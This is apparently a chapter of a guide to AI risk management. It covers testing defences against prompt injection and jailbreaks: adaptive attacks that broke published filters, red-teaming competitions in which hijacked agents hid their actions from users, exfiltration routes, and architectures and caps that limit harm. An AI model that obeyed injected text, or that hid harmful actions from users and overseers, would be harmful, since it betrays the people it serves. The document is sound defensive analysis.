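An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, is a much better test of that defence than a fixed collection of known attacks. Testers often measure the chance that an attack will succeed by running a fixed collection, which is easy to run and repeat. However, the developers may have used the same attacks, or very similar ones, to build the defence, and a real attacker can look at the defence and try something else.

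Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how large the difference can be. They separately attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. They had three automated methods and a public competition with more than 500 participants, and chose the method most likely to succeed against each defence. They set no tight limit on computing power. They checked successful attacks by hand because automatic graders can also be fooled.

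| Defence | Approach | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the trusted text | Above 95% success (as low as 1% on fixed attacks) |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attack examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attack examples | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attack examples | 96% (2% on fixed attacks) |
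| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The two figures for MELON show the risk of relying on secrecy. Its design assumes that the attacker doesn't know about a hidden second run, but the automated search got past it 76% of the time without that knowledge. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

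None of these percentages can be used in the risk formula as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Each automated attack ran a loop that tried, scored and revised many candidates, so 96% means that the loop nearly always found one that worked, possibly after many failures. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing the defences with one another, because they tested them on different tasks.

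Few real attackers have so much computing power or skill, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors still block some unsophisticated attacks. An organisation could reasonably use a lower success rate for the crude attempts that make up most of its log. It should not use that rate for all attempts, though, because one skilled person can find an attack that many unskilled people then copy. Even when an adaptive test fails to break a defence, the result provides only limited reassurance. Nasr and colleagues think that testing can't prove a defence is robust.

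Developers are adjusting their tests. OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they did so well that the tests no longer showed much. The company trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that those tests miss.

### What public competitions found

A public competition brings in more varied attackers than most organisations could hire. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The security company Gray Swan organised it with several AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants attacked 13 models working as agents, meaning they could use tools, edit code or operate a computer.

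In each of 41 scenarios, the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page. The attack had to make the model carry out a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, it also had to leave no sign of the action in the model's final reply to the user. A program checked the action in most cases, and a language model graded the reply.

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate depended more on the developer and its training methods than on the model's capability. Agents using tools, the category closest to a payment assistant, were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%.

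Participants' attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but the same attacks broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. A company that expects one careless attempt might care about the rate per attempt, but one that expects persistent attackers should pay more attention to the share of scenarios broken.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates also average over experts, beginners and people trying things out, and a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. An expert's chance against a given model could be well above the average, so 0.5% is not a safe ceiling for a determined attacker. The competition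 also excluded multi-turn attacks.

If a hijacked agent can finish with an ordinary-looking reply, its user has no reason to report anything, so a count of attempts based on user reports will miss successful attacks that stayed hidden.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger Gray Swan competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, again between 3% and 4%. When the researchers replayed a selection of the successful attacks, one query got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the situations tested, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

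These results are getting old, and some newer models resist attacks better, but the gap between models has not closed. In a November 2026 contest reported in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. The contests used different tasks, so these figures can't be used to measure how much the field has improved.

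### Results in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's own report on the model and its tests, includes prompt injection among the agent tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the main result, from a Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

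This is a substantial improvement, but The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. An attacker who studies Opus 5 need not stay within that set, and adapted attacks may succeed more often. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded at a rate of 0.5% on the benchmark. In a coding environment, an adaptive automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with extra safeguards, as VentureBeat reported from the model's system card. The tasks were different, so adaptation may account for only part of the gap.

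The setting can make an even larger difference. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in one restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, and safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%. A company should therefore look for results from a setting like its own and disregard the model's best published figure if it comes from a different one.

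Developers choose which of their own tests to publish, so independent results are a useful check. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, on Gray Swan's tracker, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. The figure for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. The choice of model can therefore change the estimate by a factor of about 40. Gray Swan had moved to version 2.0 of its prompt-injection benchmark by December, so these numbers may not be comparable with those in the July card.

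### From test results to an upper bound

Two calculations connect a test to a yearly risk. The first gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 63%.

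The other calculation accounts for uncertainty about p. A test gives only a sample, and a lucky sample makes a system look safer than it is. A one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is the highest value of p that the result doesn't rule out at that level. At that value, a result at least as good as the observed one would happen only 5% of the time. If testers repeated the test and the calculation many times, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions.

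If all n attempts failed, the upper bound is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A hundred failed attacks therefore give an upper bound of about 3%, and lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts. Srivastava lists the number of attempts needed without a success: 29 to bring the bound below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

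When Opus 5 ran with safeguards that scan what the model reads and review its risky actions, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported as a success rate of zero. Without those safeguards, the rate was 3.70%, according to The Space Lab. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios puts an upper bound of about 2.3%, or one scenario in 43, on the true success rate with safeguards. That is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. The bound also applies only to scenarios like those tested and to attackers no more skilled than the testers.

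The same caution applies when an organisation claims credit for a particular control. In an invented example from Srivastava, 12 of 40 failures led to harm without a control and 1 of 80 did with it, so the observed rate of harm fell by 96%. Dividing the upper bound on the rate with the control by the lower bound on the rate without it gives 0.41, so the organisation can safely claim a reduction of only 59%.

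A confidence bound accounts for sampling error, but not for weak attackers, an unrepresentative setting or attack techniques that don't exist yet. It also stops being valid if engineers adjust a filter until it stops the attacks that got through and then run the same attacks again. Passing that second test is almost no evidence that the filter will stop new attacks, so the engineers need a fresh test.

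### When attempts are not independent

Both calculations assume that the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others. This is often untrue of attacks on AI systems, because a wording that worked once will probably work again. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models those attacks had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT families, at least half worked again, although only a small percentage of all attempts in the competition had succeeded. One group of nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

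Published results show the effect on the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, which are from a Gray Swan test with especially strong attacks.

| Model and test | One attempt | Measured over k attempts | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks, k = 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks, k = 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
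| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, k = 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, benchmark, k = 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, benchmark, k = 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time. A likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to break and others very hard, so extra attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. In general, if p varies from case to case, the average chance of at least one success is lower than the chance the formula gives for the average p.

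The expected number of successes is still k times the average p, so if fewer organisations suffer any successful attack, those that do must suffer more of them. With 200 attempts a year and an average p of 1%, the expected number is two. If attempts are independent, 87% of organisations suffer at least one successful attack, and most suffer only a few. At the opposite extreme, every attack works against one organisation in a hundred and none works against the rest. The chance of suffering any successful attack is then only 1%, but an affected organisation suffers 200 and, at €50,000 each, loses €10 million.

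However, the formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn, because it keeps p constant. A persistent attacker's twentieth attempt may be much better than the first. In the competition, successes against most models rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Several curves became steeper at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and were reusing it. An organisation can treat the formula's result as an upper limit only if it believes that p will not rise during the year.

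Dependence between attempts also weakens the confidence bound. If testers write 30 attacks and send 20 slight variants of each, the 600 attempts provide much less evidence than 600 independent ones would. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number in each group and r is the correlation within groups. With m = 20 and a modest correlation of 0.2, the 600 attempts provide about as much evidence as 125 independent ones. Six successes would then give an upper bound of roughly 4%, compared with 2% if all 600 attempts were independent.

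Layers of defence raise a similar problem. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model behind it obeys 20%, multiplying the two gives 2%. That figure is right only if the attacks that fool the filter are as likely as any others to fool the model. Otherwise, the share that gets past both could be anything from 0% to 10%, according to the bounds that Srivastava uses. Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors and still got attacks through, so the low end of that range is a poor guess. Testing the layers together avoids the problem by measuring what gets past all of them.

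### What certified robustness does and does not bound

A certified-robustness guarantee replaces the test with a proof. For a particular input, it shows that no change within a defined set can alter the model's output. The standard example for images is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least q under noise with standard deviation σ, and q is above one half, then no change smaller than

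σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its Euclidean length over all the pixels. With σ at 0.5 and q at 0.99, the radius is about 1.16, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

Within that radius, the attacker's skill and persistence no longer matter, so the formula for k attempts does not apply. A small, stated probability of error remains, because the system estimates q from a finite number of noisy copies.

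The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than the certified radius. A large sticker on a road sign, for example, may change the picture by far more than that. The proof also doesn't show that the original answer was right, and it doesn't cover stolen models or leaked training data. It applies to each input separately, and Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for only 49% of images from ImageNet, a standard test collection.

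Language models have comparable but narrower guarantees. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) describes a filter that checks a prompt repeatedly with different tokens erased. If the filter would recognise a harmful prompt without any added tokens, an attacker can't hide that prompt by adding tokens up to a fixed limit. This helps against some jailbreaks but does little for a system that reads email from strangers, because the attacker writes the whole message and there is no harmless original from which to measure a small change.

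In a risk estimate, an organisation can put the chance of success at almost zero for the attacks a certificate covers. It still has to estimate what share of all attacks the certificate covers, and test the system against the rest.

### The payment assistant's first estimate

The firm with the payment assistant installs a filter for injected instructions and chooses a hardened model, which its developer has trained to resist them. Before the test, the firm decides to compare the upper bound, not the observed rate, with its two criteria. It hires testers who know how both defences work. They make 600 adaptive attempts by email on the complete system, and 6 of these attempts cause the assistant to send a payment to an account the testers control.

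The observed success rate is 1%. If the attempts are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2%. At that rate, a test of this size would produce six or fewer successes only about 5% of the time. The firm guesses that it will face 200 attempts a year and that each success will cost it €50,000.

At the upper bound, the expected number of successes is 200 × 0.02 = 4 a year and the expected annual loss is €200,000, ten times the €20,000 that the first criterion allows. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.98^200, or 98%. Every success costs more than €25,000, so this is also the chance of at least one loss above that amount. The second criterion limits that chance to 5%, so the assistant fails both criteria.

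The result doesn't depend on the firm's caution in using the upper bound, as the first row of this table shows.

| Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected loss | Chance of at least one €50,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% (observed) | €100,000 | 87% |
| 200 | 2% (upper bound) | €200,000 | 98% |
| 20 | 2% | €20,000 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 2% | €1,000,000 | Almost 100% |

The guess of 200 attempts a year is the least reliable number here, but the assistant would still fail if the true number were 20. At that rate, it would just meet the first criterion but miss the second by a wide margin. To meet the second at a 2% success rate, the firm could face no more than two attempts a year. Treating attempts as independent may make the 98% too high, for the reasons given above. Correcting it would not make the risk acceptable, because the expected loss is already too high and doesn't depend on independence.

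The firm could look for a better filter. With 200 attempts a year at €50,000 each, the first criterion requires a success rate of at most 0.2%, and the second requires about 0.026%, or one success in 3,900 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a filter meets the second criterion, testers would have to make almost 11,700 independent adaptive attempts without success. They would have to repeat the test after any significant change to the filter or the model.

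The test counted only payments. An email might also persuade the assistant to reveal a sole trader's bank details, and the 600 attempts don't show how often that would work. Under Srivastava's rule, the firm has to record an abstention for that risk until somebody tests it.

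## Limiting what a successful attack can do

The payment assistant exceeded its first criterion tenfold, and the firm would need almost 11,700 failed attacks to show that a better filter had solved the problem. But the firm can also reduce the average loss per successful attack, which is the last number in the formula. For example, about five times a year, attackers persuade the shop's chatbot to give a €300 discount. If the till rejects any discount above €30, five successes cost the shop €150 instead of €1,500, and the shop doesn't need to know how attackers word their requests.

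### Which measures to prefer

According to VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), under the draft standard prEN 18228 a provider should reduce risk first through inherently safe design, then through protective measures, and only as a last resort through information and training for users. Article 9 of the AI Act mentions the same kinds of measure, but VDE reads it as not setting an order.

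For a system that answers customers' email, safe design might mean giving it no tool for deleting accounts. A protective measure would be a program that blocks more than five deletions a day, and information for users would be an instruction in the manual for staff to watch for odd deletions. This order of preference makes sense because a missing tool can't malfunction, while an administrator can switch off a block, and a warning works only if a busy person remembers it. Safe design often reduces usefulness the most, though, because honest users lose the feature too.

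In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. It also advises them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

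The guidance lists well over a hundred practices without ranking them or estimating how much each would reduce the risk, so it is hard to use as a checklist. Its overall priority is more helpful because it settles what to do when a limit slows the work down. The restriction to low-risk tasks, taken literally, would rule out an agent that pays invoices. The agencies don't discuss whether a strict enough cap could make that task low-risk.

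### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its task requires. The agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that ignores this principle. To reduce friction, it gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted identity.

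It is better to check permission at every request, issue credentials that expire when the job ends, and prevent the agent from changing its own permissions. The drawbacks are mostly administrative. Somebody has to work out what access each task needs, and an unusual but legitimate task fails until an administrator grants it.

This inconvenience also leads to the usual failure, in which people add a permission whenever something breaks and seldom remove one. After a year or two, the agent can do far more than anyone intended. Least privilege also can't help much when the necessary permission is dangerous. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere on the company's devices, and a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. Narrower access would have protected the logs, but an agent that has to install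 patches could still install a bad one.

### Ordinary code between the model and its tools

When a model uses a tool, it outputs a request, such as a payment with an account number and an amount, and a separate program carries it out. Developers can have that program check each request against fixed rules first. An attacker's email that manipulates the model can change only the values in the request. The program doesn't read the email, so the email's wording can't cause an exception to the rules.

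Developers have to write the rules precisely and in advance. They can easily turn "pay only invoices that match a purchase order" into code, but not "send only truthful emails". The rules also block legitimate requests that nobody anticipated, such as a refund to a supplier who has just changed banks.

An attacker can sometimes combine permitted actions to cause harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can only search for files and move them. A prompt injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A list of permitted destinations would prevent this, while a list of forbidden ones would do so only if it included that drive.

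The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy and requiring several agents to approve actions of moderate risk. These checks may catch mistakes, but the agents could all fail from the same cause, so an organisation shouldn't rely on their checks as much as on those made by ordinary code.

### Isolation from networks and data

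Isolation removes the routes a hijacked system could use to reach anything valuable. The organisation can run the model's code in a sandbox, a closed environment with only the connections it needs, and keep agents that do different jobs on separate networks. The agencies also advise denying agents write access to their own logs, so a hijacked agent can't erase the evidence.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that answers questions about a company's database by writing Python programs. An injection might make it write a program that damages the production system or sends the data to an outside server. A sandbox blocks both, and they judge that it makes the agent no less useful. Other systems lose more usefulness when their access is restricted. A research assistant, for instance, can do little without the web.

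The remaining connections are the weak point, because a system has to deliver its results somehow. The database agent could still put confidential figures in a chart that the wrong person sees. A chatbot's reply might include an image whose web address contains the customer's data, and the customer's browser would send that data to the attacker when it loaded the image. Designers therefore also have to restrict the form of the output, for example by stripping out images and links.

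Poor separation between neighbouring agents causes a similar failure. The agencies describe an attacker who enters through a scheduling component in a customer support system and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Caps on value and rate

A value cap limits how much one action can cost, and a rate cap limits how often it can happen. Multiplying the two gives the most that can be lost in a given period. If a shop's AI assistant can issue refunds of up to €50 and no more than 20 a day, the shop can lose at most €1,000 a day in refunds, whatever the cause. An organisation that relies on a filter can rarely set such a definite limit on its losses.

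A rate cap can also limit harms that can't be priced. A support agent that can open 20 customer records an hour can leak at most 480 a day, while one without a limit might leak the whole database in minutes. The agencies also recommend rate limits because the limits interrupt long-running tasks and so disrupt attacks that need many steps.

The volume of legitimate work varies, so caps are most inconvenient when people are busiest. A shop's limit of 20 refunds may be ample in March but stop work in the week after Christmas. Managers are then tempted to raise the cap for the whole year, although a temporary increase would be enough.

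Attackers try to get around a cap by splitting the amount. A limit of €50 per refund does little to stop an attacker who can request a thousand refunds, and a limit per customer fails against one with a hundred accounts. The cap should therefore apply to the total the system pays out, and a program that the model can't change should keep track of that total.

### Reversible actions

An organisation can also set up an AI system so that people can undo its actions. An assistant might save its emails as drafts, move deleted files to a folder that is emptied after 30 days, or schedule payments for the next morning. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easily someone could reverse them, and choosing safeguards to match.

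The main cost is delay. A day's wait hardly matters for a supplier's invoice, but it would ruin a system that trades shares.

Making an action reversible helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Holding payments until the next morning prevents nothing if nobody checks them before they go out. Some harm can't be reversed. Nobody can make a competitor forget a leaked price list, and a bank may be unable to recall a transfer once the recipient has withdrawn the money. Backups also limit the harm from an attack, but they are mainly a means of recovery.

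### Approval by a person

An organisation can require a person to approve the model's most consequential actions before it takes them. The agencies would require this for actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, and they want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could manipulate it into skipping approval. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again called for clear approval points for higher-risk activities.

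Asking people to approve too many actions takes up their time and makes their approval useless. If an employee sees 200 genuine requests for every fraudulent one, almost everything she approves is fine, and she soon stops reading the requests. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this confirmation fatigue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Requiring approval for a few important decisions will probably prevent more harm than requiring it for many trivial ones.

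Even an attentive person can approve an attack if the screen doesn't reveal it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email assistant could hide confidential data in a draft reply using invisible characters, and that a file assistant could ask its user to confirm commands that only a programmer would understand. The approver also shouldn't have to rely on the model's explanation, because an attacker who controls the model may also control the explanation. For a payment, the screen should show the payee's name and the original order from the organisation's own records.

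### When the model only gives a label or a score

An image classifier or a fraud model usually just outputs a label or a score, and another system acts on it. Limiting the harm from a wrong output means restricting what that system can do when no other evidence supports the output.

A car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign might accelerate into a junction. An independent source of information makes this less likely because the attacker has to tamper with it too. The car's map may record a stop sign at that junction, or its radar may detect crossing traffic, and the designers can require the car to slow down if any source indicates danger.

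A plausibility check compares the output with what could reasonably be true, and it needs no extra sensor. A speed limit of 120 km/h on a residential street is almost certainly a misreading. If a fraud model gives a low risk score to a €9,000 transfer from an account that has never sent more than €300, a fixed rule can hold the transfer anyway.

The main drawback of checking road signs against a map is false alarms. If a car passes 500 signs a week and its map is wrong for 2% of them, outdated map entries alone will cause ten false alarms a week. If the car always follows the more cautious reading, an attacker can make it brake on a motorway by putting up a fake sign. Slowing down gradually is safer there than an emergency stop.

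Sensors are often less independent than they seem. A camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can both fail in fog. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures may make the same mistake about an altered picture. If a manufacturer updates its maps using its cars' cameras, the altered sign may eventually appear on the map.

Plausibility checks are weak in a different way, because an attacker who knows the limits can stay just inside them. The fraudster can send €290 at a time, so the bank needs a cap on the daily total to stop him.

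The same idea works for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a design in which the agent is meant to find items on the screen by two methods, and a verifier stops the run if its checks indicate an attack. The design helps only to the extent that the attacker can't control both methods, and they may be able to when everything comes from the same web page.

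### Architectures that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, puts a boundary around the language model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools. Whenever the program needs something from an email or a web page, it calls a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as an account number. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those tags against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

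If a user asks such a system to pay an invoice that contains hidden instructions to pay somebody else as well, the program still contains only one payment, and the invoice can't add another. But the attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. The policy is meant to catch this by refusing a payment whose recipient came from an untrusted source.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such patterns, which are all meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering any consequential action once a model has read it. CaMeL is their example of the code-then-execute pattern.

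| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Select a listed action, if the injection is in the user's own request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
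| Dual LLM | A planning model handles outside text only as named variables, and a quarantined model reads it | Put false content into a variable |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Put false content into the program's values |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the query that the model makes before the removal |

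The patterns can still allow the attack an organisation fears. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce or the dual LLM pattern for screening CVs. With map-reduce, an instruction hidden in one CV can't affect the other candidates' scores, but a dishonest candidate can still get himself approved, which was the recruiter's worry.

They expect plan-then-execute to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the assistant's choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what a stranger has written. The assistant loses more usefulness when the user wants an email to determine the actions, as with a request to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email.

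#### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

Published accounts disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with injections planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL eliminates nearly all of these attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as "comparatively modest". Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task completion from defences of this kind at up to 30%.

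Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two models. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other when its policy checks were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on. With so few tasks, the 37.5% figure has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system. But they also cite another group's test on messaging tasks, in which CaMeL completed only 7 of 21. Some of the disagreement between results may come from whether the checks were on. A company that plans to let an agent make payments should expect a drop in task completion closer to the banking figures than to "modest".

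No attack succeeded in any completed run that used the checks. But much of the protection came from separating planning from reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the user's task didn't require the tool that the attacker needed, so the program never included a call to it. Even with the checks off, only about 1% of attacks succeeded against the more vulnerable model. That low rate doesn't justify leaving the checks off, because the benchmark's attacks were not adaptive.

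One of the successful attacks shows how the separation can fail. A user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that would carry out any instruction with any tool, so whoever had written the file could again control the agent.

#### The 2026 successors

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets the planning model mark particular pieces of outside data as trusted, but only in the program it writes before seeing any of them. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. It has a machine-checked proof that its interpreter tracks the flow of data correctly. Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL, which has no such proof. For instance, CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it, so an attacker can sometimes infer a secret from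 a change that didn't happen.

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data comes from can't solve this, because the user did tell the agent to follow the file. A firm that pays suppliers is in much the same position, since its invoices specify whom to pay.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the whole program before any tool runs, so it can reject a bad plan before the system has spent time and money on it. It also reports how the plan would break the rule, and the planning model can then try to repair it. One of its example rules reads, in temporal logic:

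AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and a tainted value is one derived from an untrusted source. The rule allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from outside text. This is sound security, but the amount on an invoice always comes from outside. A payment assistant under this rule would therefore never pay an invoice. The firm could take the amount from its own purchase order instead, but a person would then have to handle invoices without an order.

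Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these architectures because it sets a protected agent working alone against an unprotected one that can take any action. In practice, many organisations require a person to approve every consequential action of an unprotected agent. Under that rule, an ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking anyone. FIDES, a Microsoft system similar to CaMeL, completed 50%, and Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, completed 59%. An organisation that already requires approvals might therefore get more done with such an architecture than without it.

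Prudentia also reduces the number of approvals by letting the user endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, which is less tiring. But a user who endorses a hostile email approves every action that follows from it, so that decision needs more care than any of the ten separate approvals would.

CaMeL fixes its plan before it starts, which makes it awkward for tasks that nobody can plan in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system that updates both the plan and the policy as it works. That would make agents more useful, but each update gives outside text another chance to influence the plan.

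#### Why these architectures are a borderline case

CaMeL and its successors work regardless of how an attack is worded, but they still depend on assumptions about where the threat comes from. Kolluri and colleagues state that their system, like CaMeL and FIDES, assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. It does not cover jailbreaks, malicious tool descriptions or the model's own mistakes. If the quarantined model misreads a genuine invoice for €1,000 as €10,000, a policy that checks only where the figure came from will treat the wrong amount the same as the right one. A spending cap would limit the loss in all of these cases.

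An organisation estimating risk should therefore treat such an architecture as a very strong specific countermeasure. The architecture lowers the chance that an injection succeeds, and the organisation can reduce its estimate of that chance after testing it. It doesn't set a maximum on the damage a successful injection can do, so the organisation still needs a cap.

### Whether a limited system is still worth having

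A manager could reasonably object to these limits. Companies use agents to save time, and each limit either takes someone's time or removes something the agent could have done. An agent that completes three tasks in eight may be more trouble than the work it replaces.

David C of the NCSC accepts this consequence because he thinks a language model may be the wrong choice for some systems. The Five Eyes agencies likewise tell organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, which might include dropping a process of little value. A firm could have suppliers enter invoices in a web form with a field for each item and use ordinary code to compare the entries with its orders, so that no model has to read email.

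The reply is blunt, but it rightly puts the burden on those who want an agent without limits. If an agent is worth having only without limits, its value depends on a risk that nobody has controlled, and other people may bear part of that risk. However, a fair comparison must include the people who would otherwise do the work. Clerks also fall for false invoices, and a limited agent may be safer than the clerks it replaces.

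The objection is also weaker for many ordinary uses, because an assistant can provide most of its benefit by reading, without taking the actions that cause most of the harm. An assistant that extracts the details from 50 invoices and prepares the payments has saved most of the clerk's time before any money moves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety with current models, so they ask which narrower agents are both useful and safe. An organisation can answer that for its own work by testing the proposed limits against last year's records and counting how often they would have interfered with the work.

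### The payment assistant's cap

The firm decides its assistant is still worth having under two limits, and enforces both in the payment system, where the model can't change them. Payments may go only to accounts in the firm's register of suppliers. Once the assistant's payments for the day reach €2,000, a second person has to approve any further payments that day.

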